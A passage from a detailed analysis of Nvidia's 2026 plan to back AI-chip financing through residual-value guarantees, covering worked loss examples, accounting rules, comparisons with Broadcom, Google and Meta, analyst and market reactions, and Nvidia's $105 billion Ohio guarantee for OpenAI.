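| To cover 25% of the shortfall | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |

Nvidia says its support would complement the lenders' own checks, not replace them. This is more plausible for the last contract, which leaves lenders with three-quarters of any loss, than for the first. A lender with the first contract has little reason to study chip prices, so outsiders could infer less about the chips' value from its decision to lend.

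When the guarantee applies matters even more. Suppose the customer stops paying after about two years, when the entity owes $6 billion and the chips would sell for $3 billion. If the guarantee applied only at the end of the lease, Nvidia would pay nothing and the lenders would lose $3 billion. If it also covered early default, Nvidia would pay $2.5 billion and the lenders would lose $0.5 billion.

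A guarantee that applies only when the lease ends is therefore most useful to lenders whose customers were already likely to pay their rent. It does little for those lending to risky start-ups, because these lenders worry mainly that the customer will fail in the first few years.

If the project has more than one class of lender, the contract must also specify which lenders Nvidia protects. Suppose $2.2 billion of the final $3 billion is senior debt and the chips sell for $0.2 billion. If Nvidia guaranteed all the debt, it would pay $2.5 billion and the junior lenders would lose $0.3 billion. If it guaranteed only the senior debt, it would pay $2.0 billion and the junior lenders would lose all $0.8 billion they were owed.

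### Why Nvidia can afford it

At a 75% gross margin, Nvidia earns $4.5 billion of gross profit on the project's $6 billion of chips. If it later pays the full $2.5 billion, it is still $2 billion ahead. Subtracting research and administrative costs, which were about 9% of revenue in the July quarter, would leave about $1.5 billion before tax.

Across the whole plan, if the platforms paid for complete data centres, Nvidia might sell $290 billion to $350 billion of equipment and earn roughly $220 billion to $260 billion of gross profit, also well above the $125 billion ceiling.

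As with other vendor financing, the profit offsets the cost only if the chips had no other buyer. Nvidia would also receive the profit years before it had to pay out on the guarantee, and might have spent it by then. In the six months to July 2026, it spent $46 billion, or 39% of its net income, on dividends and share buybacks.

### The guarantee as a price cut

Roytburg reported that Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called the support "in a certain sense, a price cut". Nvidia would use its own profits to make borrowing cheaper for its customers.

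The size of the cut depends on how far the guarantee lowers the interest rate. Suppose it lowers the rate on the project's $8 billion loan from 8% to 7%. The yearly payments fall from $1.49 billion to $1.43 billion, a saving of about $63 million. Five years of that saving are worth about $250 million at the start, the same as a 4% discount on the chips. If the rate fell by two points, the saving would equal an 8% discount.

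The $35 billion deal that Apollo and Blackstone arranged for Broadcom's chips gives some idea of how much a guarantee can lower interest rates. Quartz (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that most of the debt Broadcom guaranteed paid 5.75%, while the debt it did not guarantee paid 8.5%. Nvidia's support would probably save less than that 2.75-point difference, because the unguaranteed debt was riskier partly for being junior, and Broadcom's guarantee covered more than Nvidia is offering.

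A discount would cost Nvidia a certain $250 million, while the guarantee could cost anything from nothing to $2.5 billion. Ignoring partial payments and the delay before any payment, the guarantee is cheaper on average if the chance that Nvidia has to pay in full is below 10%. Nvidia knows more than lenders do about when its next chips will arrive and how much better they will be, so it may judge that chance more accurately.

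A guarantee is also easier to limit to customers who need it. If Nvidia cut its prices for a start-up, Microsoft would probably ask for the same discount. But the start-up might not get the full benefit of a guarantee, since the entity's shareholders could keep some of the interest saving by charging more rent than necessary.

Thompson also linked the plan to Nvidia's "threatened margins" in *The Capex Train Keeps Rolling*. Nvidia has since forecast a lower gross margin, so the threat was real, but this doesn't prove Nvidia designed the guarantee to protect its margin.

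### How the guarantee would appear in Nvidia's accounts

US accounting rules partly support Thompson's view. If a seller promises cash to cover a fall in resale value, the buyer still controls the product, so the seller can normally record the sale immediately. But under ASC 460, the US standard on guarantees, the seller must estimate the guarantee's value and record that amount as a liability instead of sales revenue.

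Suppose there is a 10% chance that Nvidia will have to pay the full $2.5 billion, and otherwise it pays nothing. The guarantee is then worth about $250 million, so Nvidia would record $5.75 billion of revenue instead of $6 billion. Its gross margin on the sale would fall from 75% to about 74%, as if it had given a $250 million discount.

If Nvidia later had to pay the $2.5 billion, it would record the other $2.25 billion as a loss, without changing the revenue it had already reported. The reported revenue therefore depends heavily on Nvidia's first estimate of the guarantee's value. If that estimate were close to zero, Nvidia would report almost the full $6 billion.

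Nvidia has not said how it would account for residual-value support. It classifies its existing guarantees of neoclouds' data-centre leases as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether someone defaults. It records changes in their value under other income, outside revenue and gross margin. Residual-value support might need different treatment, because its value would depend on chip prices and possibly also on a default.

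A promise to buy the chips back could have a much larger effect on revenue. If Nvidia agreed to repurchase them at a price high enough that the owner would probably accept, the rules would treat the sale as a lease. If that lease were an ordinary rental and the repurchase price were $2.5 billion after five years, Nvidia would record the other $3.5 billion as revenue at $0.7 billion a year, instead of up to $6 billion immediately. Nvidia therefore has a good reason to offer cash and leave the used chips with their owner.

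The rules also require Nvidia to consolidate the entity that buys the chips into its own accounts if Nvidia both directs the entity's most important activities and stands to bear significant losses. The entity's debt would then appear on Nvidia's balance sheet, and the chip sale would disappear from Nvidia's revenue as an internal transfer. A guarantee exposes Nvidia to losses but does not by itself give it control. Nvidia had $3.3 billion invested in infrastructure financiers in July, and it concluded that it did not have to consolidate the ones to which this test applied.

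### Comparison with Broadcom, Google and Meta

Nvidia describes its 25% limit as "substantially lower" than the support in other computing finance arrangements, but does not name any of them. Broadcom's arrangement is the closest comparison because Broadcom also supplied the chips.

The platform Broadcom announced in June 2026 aims to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028, starting with the $35 billion deal for Anthropic (Broadcom, 2026). A special-purpose entity that an Apollo business set up buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying and the chips don't sell for enough, Broadcom must cover everything the entity still owes on $30 billion of senior debt, Quartz reported. Broadcom does not guarantee a further $4.5 billion of junior debt.

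Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026) puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion, or 83% of the deal. The exposure grows as the machines are installed and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent. Broadcom can reduce its loss by taking over the lease or selling the machines. Campbell and Pau, in *Inside Broadcom’s Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, called Broadcom's involvement risky.

Nvidia's claim is correct here, since 25% is less than a third of 83%. But the percentages do not measure how safe a lender is at each stage. In the worked example, Nvidia's guarantee also covered 83% of the debt that remained when the lease ended. The main difference would come if the customer defaulted before then. With $6 billion of debt outstanding and chips worth $3 billion, a guarantee like Broadcom's would cover the whole $3 billion shortfall on senior debt, while Nvidia's would cover at most $2.5 billion and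 possibly nothing.

Broadcom's promise protects lenders against default during the lease, but Quartz calls it a "residual value support agreement", nearly the same name that Nvidia uses. So lenders can't tell from the name whether Nvidia's support would cover early default.

Google has guaranteed rent on data-centre buildings. Particle News' *Apollo Leads $35 Billion Funding Launch for Broadcom’s AI XPV Platform* mentions reports that Google backed some of the lease payments connected with the Anthropic deal, so that project may have had one guarantor for the chips and another for the buildings. Earlier, in August 2025, Google guaranteed $3.2 billion of the rent that the cloud company Fluidstack owed TeraWulf, a data-centre owner, or about 48% of the $6.7 billion due over ten years. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf's shares. TeraWulf later borrowed $3.2 billion to build the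 site, so the guarantee was as large as the debt.

Meta's financing of Hyperion, its $27 billion data-centre campus in Louisiana, is closer to Nvidia's offer in one respect, because the guarantee depends on what the property is worth when a lease ends. In October 2025 Meta sold 80% of the project to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl and agreed to lease the campus back for an initial four years, with options to extend. If Meta leaves during the first 16 years and the campus is worth less than an agreed amount, it must pay the difference, up to a cap. Press reports at the time described the guarantee as large enough to repay the bondholders.

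Meta can avoid that payment by renewing its lease, but Nvidia can't make another company renew. Land, buildings and power connections should also hold their value longer than chips. Nvidia's guarantee could therefore be more likely to result in a payment, even though it covers a smaller percentage.

All three companies appear to have promised a larger share than Nvidia is offering, which supports Nvidia's claim. Their larger promises may also make the 25% limit harder to keep. Reuters found that some lenders value the chips at less than Nvidia does, and those lenders will want either more support or a higher interest rate. Apollo, one of the six firms in Nvidia's plan, has already obtained much more support from Broadcom.

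## What analysts said about demand and risk

Nvidia and the six firms published no terms in August, so analysts had little information. Most accepted the same facts but disagreed about whether outside money made Nvidia's sales better evidence of demand and who would lose money if demand fell short.

### Whether outside money makes the sales less circular

Joseph Moore of Morgan Stanley thought the plan eased worries about circular financing because outside investors would supply most of the capital. Roytburg reported that Vivek Arya of Bank of America mostly agreed and added that Nvidia's chips are unusually easy to finance because owners can move them between operators. But analysts at UBS Global Wealth Management thought Nvidia's strategy "raises further questions about AI circular financing", according to Axios.

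Moore looked at Nvidia's share of the money. Under UBS's broader test, a guarantee can make a sale circular even when a bank provides the cash. Nvidia's share could also fall while the amount it has at risk rises. For example, if Nvidia went from funding half of $20 billion in purchases to guaranteeing a quarter of $100 billion, its share would halve, but its possible loss would grow from $10 billion to $25 billion.

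Nvidia answers that the investors will "independently underwrite" the projects, a phrase from the press release that Brookfield also published. Underwriting means examining a borrower and deciding whether to lend and on what terms. SiliconANGLE says a lender wants to know who has to pay under the customer's contract, for how long, whether they must pay for capacity they don't use, and whether they can cancel, delay or renegotiate.

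If the six firms check these four points properly, Nvidia will no longer decide alone which customers deserve credit. At Lucent, the sales team had sidelined the finance department. But a developer that relies on investors' money, some of it perhaps Nvidia's, could satisfy a lender on all four points, so independent underwriting can't show whether the developer pays its rent from its own sales.

Morgan Stanley's chief investment officer for wealth management had earlier been less reassuring, warning of "more interlocking and circular revenue relationships" among AI companies, Tom's Hardware reported. The August plan leaves those relationships in place, since Nvidia keeps the stakes it already owns.

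Morgan Stanley and Bank of America are not among the six firms, but both earn fees when technology companies raise money. Morgan Stanley helped lead CoreWeave's 2025 share offering and arranged the debt for Meta's Hyperion campus. It would gain if loans against chips became common, but US rules separate a bank's analysts from its dealmakers, so this does not discredit Moore's argument. UBS Global Wealth Management advises people who might buy such debt, which gives it a reason to be more cautious.

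Other critics were harsher. Fierce Network's *Nvidia’s $500B private equity AI funding deal isn’t a good sign* described a debate over whether Nvidia had created a new kind of investment or "just vendor financing dressed up in a fancy suit". The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *Circular financing reaches new heights*, asked whether Huang had begun to overreach. One of his readers replied that the memorandums would probably never become deals. This objection differs from the concern about circular demand, because loans that nobody makes cannot inflate Nvidia's sales. The Wall Street Journal's November report that the firms had not yet put up any money gave the reader's view some support.

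The technology writer Ed Zitron accused Nvidia of "artificially inflating its revenues" in Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To Circular Financing (Part One)*. He cited Arya's June estimate that Nvidia sold about as much to neoclouds, governments and companies running their own machines as it did to the largest cloud companies. Nvidia's new private investments in the April quarter equalled 23% of its revenue, or roughly half of its sales to those other customers. Zitron would have a strong case if all of that money had come back as chip orders, but AI developers also spend investors' money on salaries and on renting computing from the largest cloud companies, so Nvidia's investments must have funded a smaller share of those sales.

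### Demand that depends on credit

Felix Wang of Hedgeye, which sells research to investors, told Brush and colleagues that Nvidia had in effect made its chips cheaper "without really cutting GPU prices". Thompson's "price cut" is the same idea, and in the earlier example it was worth about 4% of the chips' price. Wang was concerned that future demand would become "more sensitive to credit conditions", which would make it harder to tell how much of it was real.

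Higher interest rates alone would do limited damage. In the hypothetical $10 billion deal, an extra percentage point raises the developer's rent by about 2%. A halt in lending would hurt Nvidia much more, as it hurt General Motors in 2008 when GMAC turned car buyers away. If a fifth of Nvidia's sales went to customers who needed such loans, Nvidia could lose a fifth of its revenue in a credit freeze, even if people used AI as much as ever.

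Nvidia's richest customers had already begun to rely on lenders. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised $108 billion of debt in 2025 and another $194 billion by 7 July 2026, according to Stratechery's *Nvidia’s Risky Business*. In June, Google said it would raise $85 billion by selling shares. Of the largest cloud companies, only Microsoft still had substantial free cash flow, at $19.6 billion in its latest quarter. Wang's warning would therefore apply to Nvidia even without the plan, though the plan's borrowers would have less cash to fall back on than these companies.

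David Solomon of Goldman Sachs, which hopes to sell the plan's bonds, said the markets were signalling that "there's lots of capital available". Bond investors were still willing to lend, but they wanted better terms. Their orders for these companies' bonds fell from five times the amount on sale in February to less than twice the amount in the most recent sales. By then, 86% of the bonds issued in 2026 had fallen in price, so their yields were higher than at issue.

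### Competition from other chips

CJ Muse of the investment bank Cantor Fitzgerald thought Nvidia saw the plan as "another competitive moat". Cheaper finance would help smaller data-centre companies compete with Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which are developing their own chips. 金融界's *英伟达(NVDA.US)5000亿美元AI融资局复盘* (2026), an account from a Chinese financial news site, also reported that Nvidia wanted more customers outside that group.

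Thompson sees the guarantee as a response to Google and, soon, Amazon. He thinks Nvidia's chips are probably better, but a company with limited financing may choose chips that cost less to buy. Anthropic has not depended on Nvidia's CUDA software for years, and OpenAI is moving away from using it to run its models. SemiAnalysis, which Thompson quotes, expected Google to sell more than 20% of its AI chips directly to Anthropic between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027, not counting the chips Anthropic rents from Google.

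If Muse is right, Nvidia would take some of the plan's sales from competitors. Those sales could be sound, since the customers would have bought chips from someone anyway, but they would be weak evidence that demand for AI is growing.

The financing may not protect Nvidia much from competitors, since Broadcom already backs its customers' financing with a larger guarantee than Nvidia is offering. A competitor with a good enough credit rating can match Nvidia's financing more easily than it can match Nvidia's CUDA software.

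### What people pay for AI

Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities told Axios that the optimistic case assumed "infinite demand for AI", and that sooner or later somebody would question it. Lenders, however, only need tenants who can pay enough rent until the loan is repaid.

According to Nvidia, Huang argues that customers use computing "to create revenue". In the invented deal, the developer pays $2.4 billion a year for $10 billion of chips. At the same ratio, tenants would need roughly $120 billion a year in revenue to pay for $500 billion of chips, and more to cover electricity, buildings and staff.

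Google Cloud's revenue grew 82% year over year in the second quarter of 2026, up from 63% in the previous quarter and 32% a year before. Revenue was $13.6 billion in the second quarter of 2025, so 82% growth implies about $25 billion a year later. Annualized, the increase is about $45 billion, more than a third of the rent that the whole plan would require. Google Cloud's profit margin rose from 21% to 36% over the same year, so it was not growing by selling computing at a loss.

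Google was also short of capacity. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that Google was renting computing from other companies to serve some very large customers, and that the cost might be very high for a few months.

However, Thompson thinks the customer Pichai had in mind was almost certainly Anthropic, which is not an end user. If businesses pay Anthropic $10 and Anthropic pays Google $6 of that for computing, the two companies report $16 of revenue from $10 of spending. If the $6 comes from Anthropic's investors instead, Google's revenue rises without any end user paying more. We therefore can't tell from Google Cloud's growth how much more end users are spending on AI.

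OpenAI and Anthropic's share of AI start-up revenue had risen to 89%, according to The Information. Smaller developers are the most likely to need help with financing, but together they earn only the remaining 11%. Lending to the two leaders looks safer, though if one failed, few other companies could take over so much capacity.

The industry as a whole needs far more than $120 billion a year. IEEE ComSoc's *AI Debt Wave Implications* cites analysts who calculate that companies have spent more than $1 trillion on data centres since late 2022. It also quotes a Wall Street Journal headline asking whether America will spend 9% of its GDP on AI. The newspaper said the industry was counting on this. Such spending would be nearly $3 trillion a year, or about half of what the country spends on health care. The rent on the full $500 billion would be about 0.4% of GDP, so the plan could succeed even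 if the industry's larger hopes did not.

Thompson wrote in August that if AI is as valuable as it seems, it should pay for itself, "but that hasn't happened yet". The evidence from mid-2026 fits this. Goldberg is right that demand has a limit, but Google's shortage suggests the industry had not reached it. Nvidia's own sales are a weaker test of demand, because Nvidia helps some of its customers pay. Bomey (2026) reported on 4 December, in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"*, that Nvidia would have to delay a filing about its finances.

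### Insurers, pension funds and retirement accounts

Larry Fink of BlackRock, which would earn fees for managing the money, said the deals would offer "high credit quality" and attractive yields to investors who were "overinvested in equities". Lenders get paid before shareholders, so a pension fund that sold Nvidia shares to buy chip-backed debt would probably lose less in a mild downturn. But the fund would still depend on AI spending.

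Fink's description is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement that the plan is for customers who can't yet borrow enough, or cheaply enough, because companies with high credit quality usually can. The debt could still be safer than the borrower if Nvidia guaranteed part of it or if junior lenders agreed to take the first losses. Its quality would then depend on the terms of each deal.

Goldman Sachs estimates that AI accounts for nearly a quarter of gross US investment-grade issuance, which counts new bonds without subtracting those repaid. AI's share of the bonds investors hold can be much smaller, because they replace only some of their bonds each year. An insurer that replaced a tenth of its bonds in a year, buying new ones in proportion to what was on sale, would put about 2.5% of its portfolio into AI-related bonds. That percentage would keep growing in later years if AI's share of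 issuance stayed the same.

Buying bonds from many issuers may not spread the risk much. Ares, an investment firm and large private lender, counted more than 100 financings of data centres and other digital infrastructure in twelve months. IEEE ComSoc quotes Ares's conclusion that all the risk "converges on just eight" companies: Meta, Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic.

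According to Roytburg, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine described the long-term plan in three steps: financial firms put more private investments into ordinary people's retirement accounts, raise "a gazillion dollars" for private-credit and infrastructure funds, and use the money to build data centres for AI companies to rent.

A loss would affect savers differently depending on how they save. Someone whose retirement account holds a private-credit fund bears the fund's losses directly. A traditional pension promises a fixed income, so the employer normally has to make up any shortfall. An insurer that sells annuities also owes its customers a fixed amount, and its shareholders bear any losses first. If the insurer fails, state guarantee schemes in the US protect annuity holders up to a limit, often $250,000.

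Insurers have less room for losses than their size suggests. An insurer with $100 of investments that owes its customers $92 has a cushion of $8. If $5 of those investments is chip-backed debt and the insurer loses 40% of it, the $2 loss uses up a quarter of the cushion. Apollo and KKR could suffer such losses through their own insurers, Athene and Global Atlantic.

Thompson objects that this money comes from investors who want safety. Shareholders expect prices to swing, and they see losses immediately. Private loans rarely trade, so an insurer or fund may keep reporting a loan at close to full value after the borrower has weakened. Thompson compares the plan to the financing of the Northern Pacific Railway, which paid the banker Jay Cooke a 12% commission on every bond he sold, plus $200 of its shares for every $1,000 of bonds. Other financiers refused the bonds, so Cooke employed as many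 as 1,500 salespeople to sell them to the public. In September 1873 he ran out of buyers and his bank failed, which set off a financial panic.

The comparison is useful on incentives because Goldman, like Cooke, would earn its fee when the bonds sold. But Cooke had been lending his depositors' money to the railway between bond sales, and depositors can demand it back at once. Annuity holders usually pay a penalty to leave early, so trouble at an insurer would probably spread more slowly. The railway was the better investment in one respect, because its route kept its value through several bankruptcies and the line was eventually finished, whereas chips left idle for several years would be worth very little.

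The length of the loans is another problem. Ben Emons, in *Calling All Precincts*, warned that customers might take on seven- to ten-year debt to buy chips that lose their value in 18 to 36 months. Both figures are pessimistic, given the A100's record and the shorter terms of most chip loans so far. But insurers and pension funds prefer long loans, so the firms may be tempted to lend for longer than the chips keep their value.

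The official assessments by the IMF in April, which was fairly calm, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in June, which was more worried, offer limited guidance because both came before the plan. Nothing Nvidia or the six firms published in August would answer the BIS's complaint about poor disclosure. Moody's ratings help a lender choose between chip loans but are much less useful for judging how many would fail at the same time.

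### How share prices moved

Accounts of the market's reaction differ mainly because they describe different times. The Financial Times reported the talks on Monday 10 August, and Nvidia confirmed the plan that afternoon. Nvidia's shares fell as much as 3.2% during the day (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia lines up Wall Street for a $500bn AI package*) and closed 2.79% lower (Trading Economics, 2026, *US Stocks Retreat on Monday*). They finished little changed on Tuesday (cappnotes, 2026, *Closing Look*).

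Axios's description of Nvidia as flat and Amazon as falling matches Tuesday's trading. Amazon rose more than 1% on Monday, according to TradingKey's *Today's Market Recap*, then fell 2.1% on Tuesday. Nvidia did not regain Monday's loss on Tuesday, so "down 3%" better summarizes its two days.

Monday's fall took about $150 billion off Nvidia's value of roughly $5.5 trillion. The plan caps Nvidia's guarantees at $125 billion, so their possible cost can't explain the whole fall. Investors may have taken the plan as a sign that customers were struggling to pay, or sold for unrelated reasons. 金融界 reported that Huang had announced the plan, after months of slow talks, partly to reassure Nvidia's shareholders, though the fall suggests it did not do so immediately.

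The financial firms did better, with Apollo up 6.2% and Blackstone up almost 4% on Tuesday, according to Randewich and Agarwal (2026) in *Wall Street ends down as US-Iran peace optimism fades*. Investors seem to have been more confident that these firms would earn fees than that Nvidia would gain sales. Alphabet fell 3.8%, which might support Muse's view that the plan threatened Nvidia's competitors. But Alphabet had also just borrowed $25 billion, and cappnotes blamed wider concern about AI spending.

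Later falls are harder to connect with the plan. Nvidia's shares fell for seven trading days in a row between 14 and 24 August, their longest losing streak since June 2019, according to Axios' *Nvidia under pressure after stock's unusual 7-day losing streak* (2026). Melissa Otto of S&P Global said investors had noticed that analysts were raising their forecasts for Nvidia more slowly. Another commentator, Brian Mulberry, expected investors to look closely at Nvidia's "off-balance-sheet activity", which includes its guarantees. In November the shares dropped after Huang resigned, according to Associated Press' *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026).

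## How the plan compares with Nvidia's other exposures, August to November 2026

In the month that Nvidia announced the financing platforms, it also signed an agreement under which it may have to pay up to $105 billion if OpenAI stops paying for a group of data centres in Ohio. That promise is much firmer than the platforms' guarantees, which could cost Nvidia up to $125 billion, because Nvidia has not yet committed any of that money.

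### The Ohio guarantee

Press reports in July said Nvidia was discussing larger deals, with guarantees of up to $250 billion and financing for $350 billion of chip purchases. The platforms may have grown out of the talks about chip purchases, since the platforms would also pay for chips. The Ohio guarantee, by contrast, covers only buildings and power.

SB Energy, a developer that the Japanese investor SoftBank backs, is building the campus in Pike County, Ohio, on the site of a former uranium-enrichment plant. OpenAI will lease data centres there with an IT load of about 4.25 gigawatts, meaning the power that the computers themselves use, without cooling. According to Nvidia's report for the July quarter, the guarantees work as follows:

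1. SB Energy builds the campus in nine phases. Nvidia expects the first to be finished in fiscal 2029, which begins in February 2028.
2. When a phase is ready for service and OpenAI's lease on it begins, Nvidia's guarantee for that phase takes effect.
3. If OpenAI defaults in certain ways, Nvidia must pay defined portions of the rent and power bills, but not the full cost of the site.
4. The amount Nvidia could owe on each phase shrinks over a 20-year lease as OpenAI pays.
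5. The guarantee ends when the lease does, or earlier if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating.

Nvidia should therefore owe nothing in Ohio before 2028, and it may never have the full $105 billion at risk at once. The next table assumes nine equal phases that open six months apart, with each guarantee shrinking evenly over 20 years, though the real schedule will differ.

| Years after the first phase opens | Phases open | Most Nvidia could owe |
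|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $11.7 billion |
| 2 | 5 | $55.4 billion |
| 4 | 9 | $94.5 billion |
| 10 | 9 | $63.0 billion |
| 15 | 9 | $36.8 billion |

On this schedule, Nvidia's exposure would peak in about 2032. If OpenAI had a good credit rating by then, the exposure would be zero, but OpenAI would be unlikely to default in that case anyway. The guarantee would still be in force if OpenAI did badly.

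The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* calls the contract a "residual value guaranty" and says it covers the cost of connecting the site to the power grid. But Nvidia says a default by the tenant triggers the guaranty. As with Broadcom's support for Anthropic's chips, the name doesn't reliably indicate when the guarantor pays.

In return for the guarantee, the campus will house only Nvidia's systems, with limited exceptions. At New Street Research's estimate of $35 billion of Nvidia equipment per gigawatt, filling the site once would bring Nvidia about $149 billion of sales. Gross profit would be $112 billion at a 75% margin, or about $106 billion at the lower margin Nvidia forecast in November. Nvidia would roughly break even on the first set of chips if it had to pay the whole $105 billion.

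That calculation overstates the benefit to Nvidia because OpenAI would probably have put many of the same chips in another building. But it also leaves out replacement sales. Chips wear out or become outdated long before a 20-year lease ends, and if OpenAI replaced them every five or six years, Nvidia could equip the site three or four times. OpenAI has also been moving away from Nvidia's software for running its models, so a large site that OpenAI can't fill with a competitor's chips is worth a lot to Nvidia.

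Nvidia may also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts at the site. At the same rate per gigawatt, that would add about $94 billion and bring the total to almost $200 billion, much closer to the $250 billion in the July reports.

The guarantee makes Nvidia much more dependent on OpenAI. Nvidia had already agreed to invest $30 billion in OpenAI. It also reports that one AI developer, apparently OpenAI, contributes a meaningful amount of its revenue through cloud companies. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia could lose its investment and those sales, and also have to pay out on the guarantee.

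OpenAI must still find a way to pay for the chips in Ohio. One of the platforms could buy them and lease them to OpenAI, perhaps with residual-value support from Nvidia. If OpenAI then defaulted, Nvidia could lose money on both the buildings and the chips.

### What Nvidia has promised

The table shows what Nvidia had promised as of 26 July 2026 to its customers and the companies it invests in, along with the Ohio guarantee it signed in August. It leaves out computing capacity and buildings that Nvidia is renting for its own research.

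| Commitment | Amount | When Nvidia pays | What Nvidia gets | Who loses first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New investments in private companies | $25 billion | When the company meets agreed conditions | Shares | Nvidia and the other shareholders |
| Neocloud capacity agreements | $36 billion | When nobody else rents the capacity | Chip sales, computing time and sometimes a share of the neocloud's revenue | Nvidia, if the computing time is worth less than it pays |
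| Data-centre leases meant for other companies | $20 billion | When the lease begins, unless another company has taken it over | Sites for its chips | Nvidia, as the tenant |
| Guarantees of neoclouds' leases | $3.5 billion | When a neocloud defaults | Sites for its chips and, in at least one case, rights to buy shares | Neoclouds, which have put $0.7 billion in escrow, then Nvidia |
| Ohio guarantee | $105 billion | When OpenAI defaults on a lease that has begun | A site that uses almost only Nvidia systems | Nvidia, for the payments it guarantees |
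| Residual-value support for the platforms | Nothing committed | Not published; probably when used chips sell for too little | Chip sales | Probably the chips' owners, then Nvidia or the lenders, depending on the contract |

The five signed commitments total about $190 billion, but Nvidia is much more likely to pay some of them than others. It expected to pay $18 billion of the $25 billion for new investments by January 2027, but it may never pay anything on the guarantees.

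The payments are also spread over many years. The neocloud agreements typically last six years, and Nvidia would owe the most on them in fiscal 2029, at $8 billion. Of the $20 billion in rent on leases meant for other companies, $17 billion falls due after January 2031, which gives Nvidia time to find replacement tenants.

The neocloud agreements make it easier for neoclouds to borrow from others, though they are not loans themselves. Nvidia says in its filing that it expects the agreements to let neoclouds install "incremental" Nvidia equipment. This implies that some of these sales depend on Nvidia's support, although the company also says that neoclouds have strong demand from their customers.

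The platforms would expose Nvidia to less risk per dollar of sales than the Ohio guarantee does. In Ohio, Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion to support perhaps $149 billion of initial sales, or about 70 cents per dollar. Its maximum support for the platforms would be 25 cents per dollar if they paid only for chips, or 36 to 43 cents if they paid for complete data centres. The platforms would also have outside shareholders, who would normally lose their money before Nvidia had to pay.

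#### Money already at risk

Nvidia is exposed through its investments as well as its promises. In July it held $99 billion of shares and similar investments, including about $48 billion of publicly traded shares. Nvidia was temporarily restricted from selling roughly three-quarters of the publicly traded shares, so it could not have relied on selling them quickly to pay a guarantee.

Customers also owed Nvidia $63.1 billion for products it had delivered. That equaled about 60 days of sales, up from 53 days in October 2025, because Nvidia gave customers with good credit longer to pay. The risk of default is low, but Nvidia has less cash available until customers pay.

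Of Nvidia's existing investments, those in infrastructure financiers, which raise capital for data centres and equipment, are the most similar to the platforms. Nvidia estimated that it could lose up to $4.7 billion, including money it had promised but not yet paid, on the financiers that accounting rules required it to assess for consolidation.

#### A single cause for several losses

The commitments have different triggers, but a general fall in demand for AI computing could set off most of them. Neoclouds would have more unsold capacity for Nvidia to buy, and some would default on their leases. Nvidia would struggle to find companies to take over its own leases. The platforms' chips would also sell for less, which could cost Nvidia money if it had guaranteed their value.

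Even so, the payments might be manageable. In a bad year, Nvidia could owe about $8 billion for neocloud capacity and a little over $1 billion in rent on the leases meant for others. If it also had to cover OpenAI's payments in Ohio but could spread them over 20 years, that would add roughly $5 billion, bringing the total to about $15 billion. The annual cost would be much higher if an OpenAI default required Nvidia to pay a large sum at once.

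A fall in sales would hurt more. Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter was equivalent to $463 billion a year. A 20% drop would reduce annual revenue by about $93 billion and, at a 75% gross margin, gross profit by about $69 billion. Nvidia's current profits overstate how easily it could pay out on its guarantees, because the guarantees are most likely to be called when those profits have fallen.

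### What changed in the November results

Nvidia reported its results for the October quarter on 17 November. Revenue was $115.8 billion and net income was $65.3 billion, both roughly double those of a year earlier. Wheatley (2026) noted in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that the earnings call was the company's first since Huang's resignation.

The ceiling on Nvidia's guarantees rose from $108.5 billion to $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). That is slightly more than Nvidia's revenue for the quarter and 1.8 times its net income. The Ohio guarantee still accounted for $105 billion, so the whole increase came from other guarantees, which grew from $3.5 billion to about $13 billion in three months.

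The increase probably did not come from the platforms. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that the six firms had not yet put up any of the $500 billion. International Business Times also says the guarantees in the total pay out when a partner defaults, which fits guarantees of data-centre leases better than a promise about the price of used chips. But this evidence is indirect, because Nvidia could have promised support to a project before its lenders provided any money, and that support might also cover a default.

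Nvidia had paid nothing on any of its guarantees by 25 October, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026) reported. This is reassuring about the neoclouds' leases but not about Ohio, which accounts for 89% of the ceiling. No phase there is due to open before 2028, so OpenAI could not yet have defaulted on a guaranteed lease.

Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, put Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, of which $390 billion was for supplies. The closest equivalent total in July, which excluded the guarantees, was $422 billion. If the two totals cover the same things, Nvidia's commitments other than supplies rose from $143 billion to about $150 billion. These other commitments include the investments, neocloud agreements and leases in the table, as well as the capacity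 and buildings Nvidia rents for itself and its spending on equipment. Some items could have grown a lot while others shrank, but their total changed much less than the guarantees or the supply commitments.

#### When the promises take effect

Kress said in November that Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds take effect only once the neocloud has secured its financing and the capacity is working and has been accepted. She also promised to remain disciplined and selective about new financing.

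These conditions protect Nvidia if a neocloud can't raise the money or finish the building, but not if the building is finished and nobody wants the capacity, which is the main risk in a downturn.

They also leave lenders with the risk of delay. Suppose a neocloud borrows $10 billion at 8% to build and equip a data centre, and the work finishes a year late. The neocloud owes $800 million in interest for that year but receives nothing from Nvidia. A lender can still use Nvidia's promise as a reason to lend, just as a bank may lend to a builder who has a buyer waiting, but the lender must be confident that the neocloud can finish the data centre.

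Technopolis News reports that the Ohio guarantee has similar conditions, requiring financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment to be under way. These conditions seem easier to meet than the terms in Nvidia's August filing, under which the guarantee for each phase generally starts only when the lease does. The filing is the better guide because it summarises the contract.

All these figures depend on Nvidia's accounts. In August, Nvidia's managers concluded that its disclosure controls, the procedures for getting required information into its filings, were effective. The material weaknesses it acknowledged in early December make the November figures less certain, though not necessarily wrong.

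### Why supply commitments matter

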